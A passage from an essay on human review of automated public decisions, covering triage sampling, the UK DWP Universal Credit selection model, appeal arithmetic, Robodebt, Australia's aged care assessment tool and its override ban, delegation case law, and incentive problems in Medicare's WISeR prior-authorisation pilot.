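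The new arrangement leaves some people in the unflagged files worse off. Those files contain 1,200 errors. If the old officers were equally good at correcting every kind of error, they corrected about 360 of these, while the new arrangement corrects about 10. Around 350 people a year, including claimants wrongly refused, therefore lose a correction they would have received before, and they are unlikely to find out. The unflagged group as a whole still gets slightly fewer wrong decisions, because the old officers also changed about 440 more right decisions to wrong ones there.

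If the 360 old corrections were mostly typing mistakes, a better input check could catch those mistakes instead. If some of the corrections involved late wages, dropping the review removes a protection for which the office has no substitute.

The result also depends heavily on the share of errors, *s*, that the triage system finds. Officers correct 2,250 × *s* errors in the flagged files and about 25 × (1 − *s*) in the sample. To match the old total of 900 corrections, *s* has to be about 40 per cent. About 20 per cent is enough to keep the year-end number of wrong decisions from rising, because officers who handle fewer files change fewer right decisions to wrong ones. Picking 10,000 files at random would find 10 per cent of the errors. An office that wants to protect people who need a correction should use the 40 per cent figure, and even then the corrections will go to different people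 than before.

A supplier's claim that its system finds 60 per cent of errors may come from old cases, so the office needs the random sample to see whether the claim holds up. If triage works as planned, the sample contains about 13 errors and the reviewers find 10. If triage has slipped to 40 per cent, the unflagged files hold 1,800 errors, the sample contains about 20, and the reviewers find 15. To estimate the total, the office divides the errors found by the catch rate and multiplies by 90, since the sample is one-ninetieth of the unflagged files:

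15 ÷ 0.75 × 90 = 1,800.

Without the division it would report only 1,350.

Careless review of the sample, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, can hide the failure completely. Suppose triage now finds only 40 per cent of errors, and officers catch only 6 of the 20 errors in the sample, or 30 per cent. An office that still assumes a catch rate of 75 per cent will estimate 720 remaining errors and conclude that triage finds about 62 per cent of the total, slightly better than the supplier promised. The office therefore has to measure the catch rate in the sample, for example by adding files with known errors. It could also mix the sample with the flagged files without telling officers which are which, because officers who know that errors are rare in the sample may stop looking carefully, as in Wolfe's experiments.

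The reviewers will also wrongly change about 5 correct decisions in the sample, so a second officer should confirm each change before the office counts it as an error found. Even if triage works as planned, chance alone would lead the reviewers to find 15 or more errors in about one year in twelve. A sample of this size can give an early warning, but a proper test needs more cases.

The sample is better at exposing a recurring fault. If 200 of the 1,200 unflagged errors come from late wages, the sample will include about two of them, and a reviewer has roughly an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one. One case may be enough if the reviewer asks why the total was wrong and someone fixes the calculation for everybody.

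### Selecting Universal Credit claims

Universal Credit is the UK's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. In 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff ask claimants for evidence and correct any errors in their claims. Staff had reviewed over a million claims by the end of March 2025, and the department aimed to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The government has since extended the programme to 2031 and announced similar reviews for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people (PublicTechnology, *DWP to extend benefit error review regime*, 2025).

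In 2026 the DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The reviewers check claimants' circumstances rather than a decision made by software, so the trial is better evidence of how triage affects the people it selects than of how well people correct automated decisions.

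The department says that its staff will always decide the selected cases. It also says that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, and that some of the model's criteria have to stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The department says the reviews are meant to find changes that claimants have not reported, and are not fraud investigations.

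Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. They also say that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. If that share held for the first million reviews, about 790,000 examined claims the department was already paying correctly.

The 21 per cent figure can also support the model. At that rate, staff have to review a million claims to find 210,000 errors. If better selection doubled the rate, they would find as many in half a million reviews, and hundreds of thousands of people would avoid a review. That would benefit claimants as well as the department, provided the department used the improvement to review fewer people rather than to find more errors.

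A model that selects cases better on average could still be unfair to some groups. Suppose that reviews find an error in 30 per cent of all flagged claims but in only 10 per cent of those from disabled people (these figures are invented). The model would then be flagging disabled people on weaker grounds than others. The department's assurance that staff make the decisions doesn't address this unfairness, because claimants have to go through the review before staff decide.

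Training a model on review results can make the problem worse. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows that review results from an earlier system were fed back into the algorithm. If staff review one group more often, they will record more errors in that group even if its error rate is no different from everyone else's. A model trained on the raw counts may then flag the group again. Reviewing a random sample from every group would give the department a fairer comparison.

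A mistaken flag can do harm even when the reviewer reaches the right answer. In the system that The Guardian described, the department paused payment while a person reviewed a flagged claim. A senior official later told MPs that the department had stopped doing this routinely after complaints from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Claimants still have to produce evidence, and the department does not record how long it takes to contact people under review, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the reviews and is based on interviews with 22 claimants. The interviews can show what a review is like for claimants, but 22 of them can't establish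 how often reviews go badly.

In the example office, 8,200 of the 10,000 flagged decisions are right. If review leaves these decisions unchanged, the catch rate and the wrongful-change rate show no harm, even when the people affected lost a fortnight's money or spent days looking for documents. The office should record delays and requests for evidence separately, and keep paying people during the review where it can.

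Confidentiality makes mistaken flags harder to challenge. A claimant who doesn't know why the model flagged her can't point out that it relied on an old address. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, called for departments to be open about their use of machine learning. DWP could keep the exact criteria secret and still tell each claimant which facts it wants to check. It could also give outside auditors full access, as German law allows.

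### A right that each person holds

If the law entitles every claimant to a human decision, the example office's new arrangement leaves 89,000 of them without one. Reducing the total number of errors does not make up for this, because each claimant holds the right individually. Article 22 of the GDPR grants a right of this kind.

In a 2016 statement to the German parliament, the tax judge Brandt argued that the tax authorities' duty to investigate follows from the rule of law, because the state may take only what a taxpayer owes. The Fiscal Code keeps that duty for every case but lets officials consider cost and experience when they decide how far to investigate. A machine check may therefore be enough for a simple return, although it satisfies only a right to a correct assessment, not a right to have a person decide.

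The usual reply is that everyone can still appeal, but that isn't enough if the law requires access to a person before the decision takes effect, rather than just at some stage. Relying on appeals also means the care worker has to spot a mistake herself, when an officer might once have corrected it before she heard of the refusal.

However, the old review is a weak standard of comparison because, with two minutes a file and a catch rate of 30 per cent, it may not have met a legal requirement of meaningful human involvement either. If so, the office could be replacing a nominal review for everyone with a real one for some. This is a good reason to reform the old review, but it doesn't entitle the office to decide which claimants get no human review.

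The office could instead choose cases by the decision's effect on the person. If 10,000 of its decisions a year are refusals, as in the earlier example of telephone calls, the 180,000 minutes it planned to spend on flagged cases would allow an 18-minute review of every refusal before it takes effect. An officer would then open the care worker's payslips even if no filter had flagged her. The office could draw the 1,000 random cases from the payments, most of which would go out unreviewed, much as German tax offices accept returns as filed.

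Reviewing only refusals would miss most wrong payments, including underpayments unless the office treated a reduced award as a refusal. If refusals contain less than about 40 per cent of the errors, officers would correct fewer errors than under the old review. The office would still need a legal basis for its automated payments, but a person would examine every claim the software marked for refusal before it was refused.

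## Moving review after the decision or leaving it to appeal

Many agencies do not have the staff to review every refusal before it takes effect. They can issue decisions first and have officers review them later, or only when someone objects. Both options get decisions out faster, and the second also saves most of the staff time.

Suppose officers in the example office read each refusal a month after it went out. They might catch more errors than before, because some claimants would have sent in documents by then, and the care worker would eventually get her money. But she would have gone a month without it, which is the kind of harm that distinguished *Goldberg* from *Mathews*, and paying her the arrears would not reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

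Leaving review to appeal also shifts work from officers to claimants. An officer who approves a refusal is supposed to check that the evidence supports it, but on appeal the claimant usually has to show that it doesn't, and errors that claimants don't report go unnoticed.

### From 2,000 errors to 160 corrections

The example office, whose figures are all invented, makes 3,000 wrong decisions a year. Suppose that 2,000 of them go against the claimant and the other 1,000 pay people too much. If officers look only on appeal, the number of errors they correct is

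errors against the person × share who notice × share who appeal × share who succeed.

Each share counts only the people who got through the step before. If half of the wrongly treated claimants notice the error, 20 per cent of those appeal, and 80 per cent of those win, the result is

2,000 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 160.

Appeals therefore correct 8 per cent of the errors against claimants, and practically none of the 1,000 overpayments.

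The office's officers spent two minutes on each file and caught 30 per cent of wrong decisions. If they were equally good at catching every kind of error, they corrected 600 of the 2,000 wrong decisions against claimants in advance, and appeals would have corrected 8 per cent of the remaining 1,400, or 112. Without the advance review, appeals would correct 160 of the 2,000, compared with 712 corrected by review and appeals together. The office's total number of wrong decisions would rise by less, from about 2,470 to 2,840, because officers would no longer change 485 right decisions a year to wrong ones. The rise in the total therefore understates what claimants lose.

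The formula also shows where to improve an appeal system. If the appeal officers never made a mistake, they would correct 200 errors, only 40 more than before. If a clearer letter raised the share who notice from 50 to 80 per cent, they would correct 256. If a simpler form doubled the share who appeal, they would correct 320. The UK's safeguards that apply on request depend on the same steps.

Real appeal rates are often low. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled people, and often require approval before treatment. According to the health research organisation KFF, these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9.6 per cent of all denials. The example office's 8 per cent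 is a share of wrong decisions only, so the two figures are not comparable. KFF's figures do not show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

A reversal rate above 80 per cent does not by itself show good protection, because the rate can rise while protection gets worse. In the example office, 200 wrongly treated claimants appeal and 160 of them win. Suppose another 300 people appeal against correct decisions and lose, so that the office reverses 32 per cent of the decisions it reconsiders. A longer appeal form then deters half of the people with good cases and nearly all of the others, leaving 100 appeals from the first group and 10 from the second. The office now reverses 80 of 110 decisions, or 73 per cent. Its reversal rate has more than doubled, although it has corrected errors for only half as many people.

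### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year of work and honestly claims benefits for the other half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income in every fortnight when she had no work. The care worker's agency made a similar mistake by counting wages in the wrong period.

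The government asked people to explain such differences. If they did not produce better evidence, it could treat the average as their real income and demand repayment. Whoever claims a debt normally has to show that it exists, but under Robodebt people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia declared, with the government's agreement, that the averaged income in that case could not establish a debt.

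People could ask for a review, but this did little for anyone who had lost their payslips. Whether a later review protects people therefore depends on what the reviewer does when neither side has the evidence. If the reviewer lets the debt stand, the claimant carries the burden of proof. An agency can reasonably ask new applicants to show that they qualify, but it should have its own evidence before it takes money back or stops a payment.

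### Fraud findings that nobody read

Michigan's MIDAS system accused people of fraud without prior human review and left them little chance to appeal. The claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) alleged that they had ten days to answer the system's questionnaire and 30 days to appeal the finding. Many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts, so some first heard of the accusation when the state took their money, by which time the appeal deadline had usually passed.

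An appeal officer with full powers can't help people who don't know they have anything to appeal. If only 5 per cent of the example office's wrongly treated claimants noticed the error in time, its appeal officers would correct 16 errors a year instead of 160. Before accusing someone, an agency should at least confirm that its message reached them, and have a person examine the evidence if they don't answer.

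### A discretion that the software left out

Australians on unemployment benefits have to complete activities such as appointments, or risk losing the payment. In 2022 Parliament gave officials further discretion over whether to cancel a payment when someone failed to complete an activity. The software never included this step. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, it kept cancelling payments automatically, and officials did not consider whether to cancel them. The employment department had wrongly assumed that the staff who drafted the law also knew how the software worked.

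The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers came across it while advising on another matter. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that quality checks had also missed the error, and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found the agencies' actions "contrary to law".

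Very few of the people affected could have found this error. Someone who had missed an appointment without a good excuse would have had no reason to doubt the cancellation, and she would not have learned from it that an official should have considered her circumstances first. Some people would probably have lost their payments anyway, but nobody can tell how many, because no official made the decision that the law required.

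The department has since been reviewing each affected case and paying compensation. This review also comes after the decision, but the department does it without waiting for people to ask, and only that kind of review would have reached most of them. Agencies should also compare their software with the law whenever the law changes.

### The Australian aged care tool

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for help that lets older people stay at home. It has eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An assessor, who usually visits the person, records their health and circumstances in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

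Assessors have had no power to change either result since 1 November 2025. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance from the health department had promised them an override. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. An email in the Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were still agreeing on "dot points on override" less than three weeks before the change.

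The legal basis for the change was also unclear to some who had scrutinised the rules. The opposition senator Paul Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, said that he had found the ban on overrides in a user guide for assessors, and that the rule cited there did not mention them. An official needs legal authority to replace a result, so this omission does not mean that assessors kept the power to do so. The Ombudsman later concluded that current law does not give them that authority.

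The arrangement still involves several people. After the assessor enters the information, a second person, the assessor delegate, checks it against the assessor's notes and signs the decision. The delegate can find a wrong entry but cannot replace a result that is wrong for the person. If someone objects afterwards, a third person reviews the decision.

### The argument from consistency

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the tool on 4 June in the Australian Department of Health's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said assessors use their judgment to record a person's needs, and the software then applies the legal rules, which "have to be the same for everyone". Many organisations carry out the assessments, so the same person might otherwise get more money from one than from another. The department adds that funding is limited and that standard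 rules share it out fairly, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Rae denied that the government had introduced the algorithm to save money.

This argument is reasonable. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, so generous assessors in one region could make people elsewhere wait longer. Judges and other professionals often make results worse when they override software, and an assessor who likes a client may do the same.

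But applying a rule consistently does not help if the rule fits some people badly. The grid in *Heckler* had an exception for people whose abilities it did not match, but the Australian assessors had no such exception. According to the *Hindustan Times* article, the tool combines 11 measures, each with its own rate of error. Experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and there is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the care people turned out to need. A mistake of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

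A ban on overrides may not even produce consistent decisions. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can still record the person's needs as more severe, and nobody could tell this from an honest assessment. If she could override the result but had to give a reason, the department could compare overrides between organisations and correct those that went too far.

Rae also pointed to shorter waits for an assessment, which had reached ten months at their worst and now had a median of under a month. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the ban on overrides. These figures do not show that the ban saved any time, because a median is often lower than an average and the government reorganised the whole assessment system at about the same time.

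### What the requests for review show

People made 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had dealt with 606 of them, according to Liao. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. Liao does not explain the remaining 65.

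The department's reversal rate was 59 per cent of the decisions it confirmed or changed, but 22 per cent of all those it had dealt with. The difference is mostly due to people who withdrew. Some may have received what they needed in another way, while others may have given up, become too ill or died.

The appeal rate matters more. In another interview on 2 July, which the Australian Department of Health also published, Rae said the system had completed 260,000 assessments in six months and that half a per cent had led to a request for review. He proposed using this record to estimate how many people the tool fails. This would count only those who noticed a problem and asked for a review. Even if every request had succeeded, reviews would have changed only one result in 200. If the tool were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, at least three-quarters of its errors would have remained.

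People also often don't know how the tool reached its score, which makes the score hard to challenge. Rae said a review takes 90 days, which is a long time for someone whose health is failing. John Wilson's family paid A$2,000 for a ramp and a rented fall monitor while he waited for help. SBS News reported that he died in late April, three weeks before his funding came through. His case shows why a successful review can come too late, but it does not show that the algorithm scored him wrongly.

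In June the government created a faster route for people with motor neurone disease because the tool had repeatedly failed to detect how quickly they were deteriorating. People with other conditions that progress as fast still depend on the tool's usual ranking.

### The Ombudsman's report and the new route

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes gives the fullest account in English. Anderson found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He said public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". He also found the department had not complied with two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt. Under the first, agencies that automate decisions should explain in plain language how they do it,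 let people seek review, and publish enough about the software for outside experts to examine it. The second was to make an institution responsible for watching over such decisions and auditing them.

The department had also not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. This weakens both the case for simply trusting assessors and the department's case, since the algorithm depends on what assessors enter. *Aide à domicile* (2026), from the French site Social Mag, reports that the Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults. A supervising team could have learned from the cases people brought to it.

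The department replied that it had tested the tool's questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson answered that these trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results.

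The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The local paper Orange City Life reports that Anderson described many outcomes as inappropriate. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples show that the tool fails some people, but not how often. It is also unknown whether assessors with an override would correct more results than they made worse.

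Anderson nevertheless recommended a law that lets delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The case for such a law doesn't depend on a measured error rate, because when a delegate can see that a result is wrong for the person, somebody should be able to change it, however often that happens. The error rate matters for deciding how widely to use overrides and how closely to check them.

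*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported on 2 July that the Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, against the votes of the governing Labor Party. The bill would also require decision letters to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment, but the Senate's vote alone could not make it law. In November, a Senate committee again asked for a law allowing human intervention at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, adds that the committee has extended its inquiry by a year and that Labor senators reserved their comments until the final report.

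According to the same summary, Rebekha Sharkie, an independent-minded member of the lower house, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed the underspend on care providers expanding too slowly. If he is right, a shortage of carers may still justify rationing, but it is harder to argue that the money would have run out that year.

The government prefers a narrower route for exceptional circumstances and expects to open it in January 2027. Rae described the idea in July, before the details were settled. A delegate who accepts the recorded information but thinks the result does not meet the person's needs could refer the case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to decide it.

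Referral to the department has one clear advantage over an appeal, because the older person does not have to notice the error or ask for anything. But the delegate who knows the case still could not change the result. The head of the department could, but would know the case only from the file. The extra step will take time, and staff may refer few cases if they think the department wants few. Rae suggested that people already assessed should seek a new assessment rather than have their old one reopened. According to UA.News, Anderson doubted that referral to the department would be enough. The government has ordered an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

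### When later review is enough

Later review works best when the agency can fully repair the harm. A refund with interest may repair a small overcharge, but it can't make up for the months an older person spent without care. If a claimant who wins after 90 days would already have lost her home, health or job for good, someone should examine the decision before it takes effect.

The agency can reduce the harm by suspending the decision until the appeal is over. This would have let the Australian jobseekers keep their payments, but it wouldn't help the care worker. She is a new claimant, so she would still have no money while the refusal was suspended. She would need a provisional payment. The office would then pay some people who turn out not to qualify, and might never get the money back, so it would have a good reason to decide appeals quickly.

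The letter also has to let the person recognise a mistake. The care worker would learn almost nothing from "Your income was over the limit". If the letter listed the payments of 2 and 30 April and showed that the software had counted both as April income, she could see what had gone wrong. Publishing an algorithm helps experts examine it, but a claimant needs to know which facts decided her own case.

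Appealing has to be easy for people who are ill, busy or bad at forms. An agency can accept appeals by telephone, and start the appeal period only when it has good reason to think the person has read the decision. Many will also need help. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, an Australian charity, saw requests for information and support rise by 50 per cent in three months, according to the *Hindustan Times* article.

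Finally, the reviewer needs powers like those that *Boumediene* required, so that she can accept new evidence and substitute the right result.

Suppose the example office did all this, and 80 per cent of wrongly treated claimants noticed the error, 60 per cent of those appealed and 90 per cent of those won. Its appeal officers would correct 864 errors (43 per cent of the total), up from 712 under the old arrangement. If 1,500 other people also appealed and each appeal took an hour, the work would take 2,460 hours a year, compared with 3,333 for the hurried advance review. A good appeal system can therefore protect more people than a poor review of every case.

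Reviewing refusals only on appeal would still leave 1,136 people with a wrong decision, probably including many of those least able to read the letter or make the call. The 873 hours saved would be enough for 18-minute reviews of about 2,900 refusals. The office could first review refusals that might make someone lose their home, before they take effect, and then a random sample of refusals that nobody has contested.

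## Delegating the review to another person, a contractor or another AI system

An agency that is short of officers can also keep the review and change who does it. A minister does not read every file, and a judge may leave a hearing to a junior colleague, so courts have had to decide how much of the work an official can hand over and still be the one who decides. They had only people in mind, but their answers are a useful starting point for contractors and AI systems.

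### What an official may leave to someone else

In the leading American dispute, the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies in Kansas City could charge for buying and selling livestock. A statute promised the agencies a "full hearing" first. They brought fifty lawsuits, which reached the US Supreme Court together in 1936. The Court later summarised their complaint as being that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The lower court had refused to consider this claim, but the Supreme Court held that it had to, because the official who decides must "consider and appraise" the evidence.

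This rule, which lawyers often shorten to "the one who decides must hear", still allows much of the work to be delegated. The Secretary did not have to hear the testimony in person. An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then weighed it himself.

When the dispute came back in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down the order for a different reason. The officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the Secretary adopted them almost unchanged without first giving the market agencies a chance to answer them. An officer who adopts a refusal drafted by software does something similar if the claimant cannot see the draft and reply to it.

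The Court was much less willing to examine how carefully the Secretary had considered the evidence. He testified that he had dipped into the record and read the written arguments. In 1941, in a later round of the same dispute, the Court said nobody should have questioned him about this. American courts still rarely allow such questions without strong signs of bad faith. The law can therefore require an official to consider the evidence while giving a claimant almost no way to prove that the official didn't. The agency can find out more easily whether the official did, by checking its own logs.

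British law reaches a similar result through ministers' accountability to Parliament. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was the minister's. Ministers have too many powers to exercise them all personally, and a minister who leaves an important matter to someone too junior has to answer for it in Parliament.

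The *Carltona* principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. The law had required the Secretary of State to consider his detention personally, but a junior minister had signed the order. The principle covers officials within the minister's own department, whom the minister can instruct and discipline. A private company is outside that chain of command, so the government generally needs legislation before a contractor can make its decisions. The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 allows this for some functions.

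*United States v. Raddatz* (1980) concerned how far a judge can rely on a hearing held by someone else. Herman Raddatz, charged with illegally receiving a gun, said that federal agents had promised to drop the charges if he cooperated, and he asked the court to exclude his statements to them. A magistrate, who did not have a judge's life tenure, heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended admitting the statements. The judge agreed without hearing the witnesses himself.

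The Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four, because the judge had made his own decision from the record and could have rejected the recommendation or called the witnesses again. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that nobody can fairly decide from a transcript who is lying. The majority partly agreed, saying that rejecting the magistrate's view of a witness without hearing that witness would raise serious questions. The judge could therefore accept the magistrate's view from the transcript alone but would probably need a new hearing to reject it. A benefits officer is in a similar position if approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it means reopening the file.

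Together, these cases let an official leave others to gather the evidence, summarise it and recommend a result, but she has to weigh the important evidence herself and remain free to reach a different result. Summaries are the hard part because whoever writes one can end up deciding the disputed question. Suppose the only dispute is which month the care worker's wages belong to, and a colleague collects the payslips and writes "April income: over the limit". By relying on that summary, the officer would hand over the decision without noticing. A safer summary would list each payment with the date it arrived and the month in which the claimant earned it, and link to the payslips.

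### A contractor with a share in each denial

A contractor with well-qualified reviewers can still protect people badly if its income depends on what the reviewers decide. A clear current example is in Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and disabled people. About half of its 67 million members have the traditional, government-run version, which seldom requires doctors to get approval before treating someone. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. For certain treatments, such as steroid injections for pain, doctors there must either ask for approval first or have their claim checked before Medicare pays. A different technology company does the checking in each state, with the help of AI.

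The companies in CMS's WISeR model must have a clinician review every proposed denial. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, denials "cannot be performed solely by technology", while the agency wants automatic approvals wherever possible. This division is sensible because wrong denials usually do the most harm.

The payment rule works against it. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns nothing for approving a request. For a denial that stands, it earns

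regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25 per cent × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area. The discount accounts for the share of claims Medicare already refused before the pilot, and the multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 per cent, depending on the company's quality score. In a hypothetical example with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 5 per cent, a company with a 100 per cent multiplier earns $475 for the denial, and one with a 90 per cent multiplier earns $427.50.

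Medicare's ordinary claims contractors have no such interest in the result. CMS reimburses them for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the US Congress's audit office.

CMS argues that its rules discourage wrong denials. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* points out that a company gets only one payment per patient and treatment and has to review every resubmitted request at its own expense. The company loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

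These safeguards are worth having, but losing the payment only takes back what the company gained from the wrong denial. Suppose doctors and patients get one wrong denial in ten overturned. The company then earns an average of $427.50 per wrong denial, before its costs. To cancel that gain through overturned denials alone, CMS would have to take back the $475 and also fine the company $4,275 for each overturned denial. If doctors and patients got half of the wrong denials overturned, a fine of $475 would be enough.

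Appeals are also awkward to bring. A doctor can resubmit a request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But formal appeal rights begin only after she has given the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment.

The quality score does little to change this. Falling from the best score to the worst costs a company 10 per cent of its payments, and a company paid for 10,000 denials could make that up with about 1,100 more. Removal from the pilot is a stronger threat, but it depends on the audits finding incorrect denials and on CMS being willing to lose the company that handles a whole state.

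The clinician's employer therefore pays for her time, and is paid when she confirms the software's denial but not when she overrules it. CMS's guide sets a three-day deadline for most decisions but no minimum time for her review. She may have the authority to disagree but lack enough time and freedom from penalty, two of the other conditions for effective review. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, critics doubt that a clinician's final say can overcome automation bias when workloads are heavy.

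There is still little evidence about the results. EFF, an American digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS chose these treatments because it believes doctors overuse them, so high denial rates do not prove that the denials were wrong. The records also show that Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, acted against its short-term interest by telling CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready.

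Patients in the six states are getting fewer of these treatments. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other treatments by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. In The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, economists argue that the pilot could save money but needs close monitoring, because companies earn more when they deny more treatment.

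WISeR also moves the decision itself, because the ordinary contractor pays or refuses a claim based on a company's review. Hanson quotes GAO's conclusion that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Under WISeR no public official weighs the evidence before the first denial, whereas in *Raddatz* a judge still had to consider the magistrate's recommendation. Congress may end the pilot, since the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

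An agency that needs a contractor can avoid rewarding refusals by paying the same fee for every case, whatever the result. If the care worker's agency instead paid a contractor a share of the benefits saved, the contractor would earn money from her refusal for as long as she did not contest it. A flat fee still rewards speed, so the contract would also need to limit each reviewer's workload, and the agency's own officers would have to decide a sample of approvals and refusals again.

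### A letter without a decision

Delegating to software can leave it unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian who owed tax and interest received a letter from the tax office saying he could pay a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest, by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office then asked for more interest and explained that the letter had been a mistake. An officer had entered some details into a template, a computer had produced the text, and nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

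The Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, as agencies increasingly make complex decisions without a human mental process.

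The majority's view could help or hurt someone like the care worker. If a refusal requires a mental process, she could argue that the agency has not yet decided her claim, but a court might then find that there is no decision to review. She also could not rely on an approval, since the agency could later disown it.

Legislatures can settle in advance whether a computer's output counts as a decision and who answers for it. Australian social security law treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the responsible official's own. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Such rules do not ensure that anyone has examined the case.

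Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform may let software remove someone's post, and the user can then complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide such complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The smallest companies are exempt.

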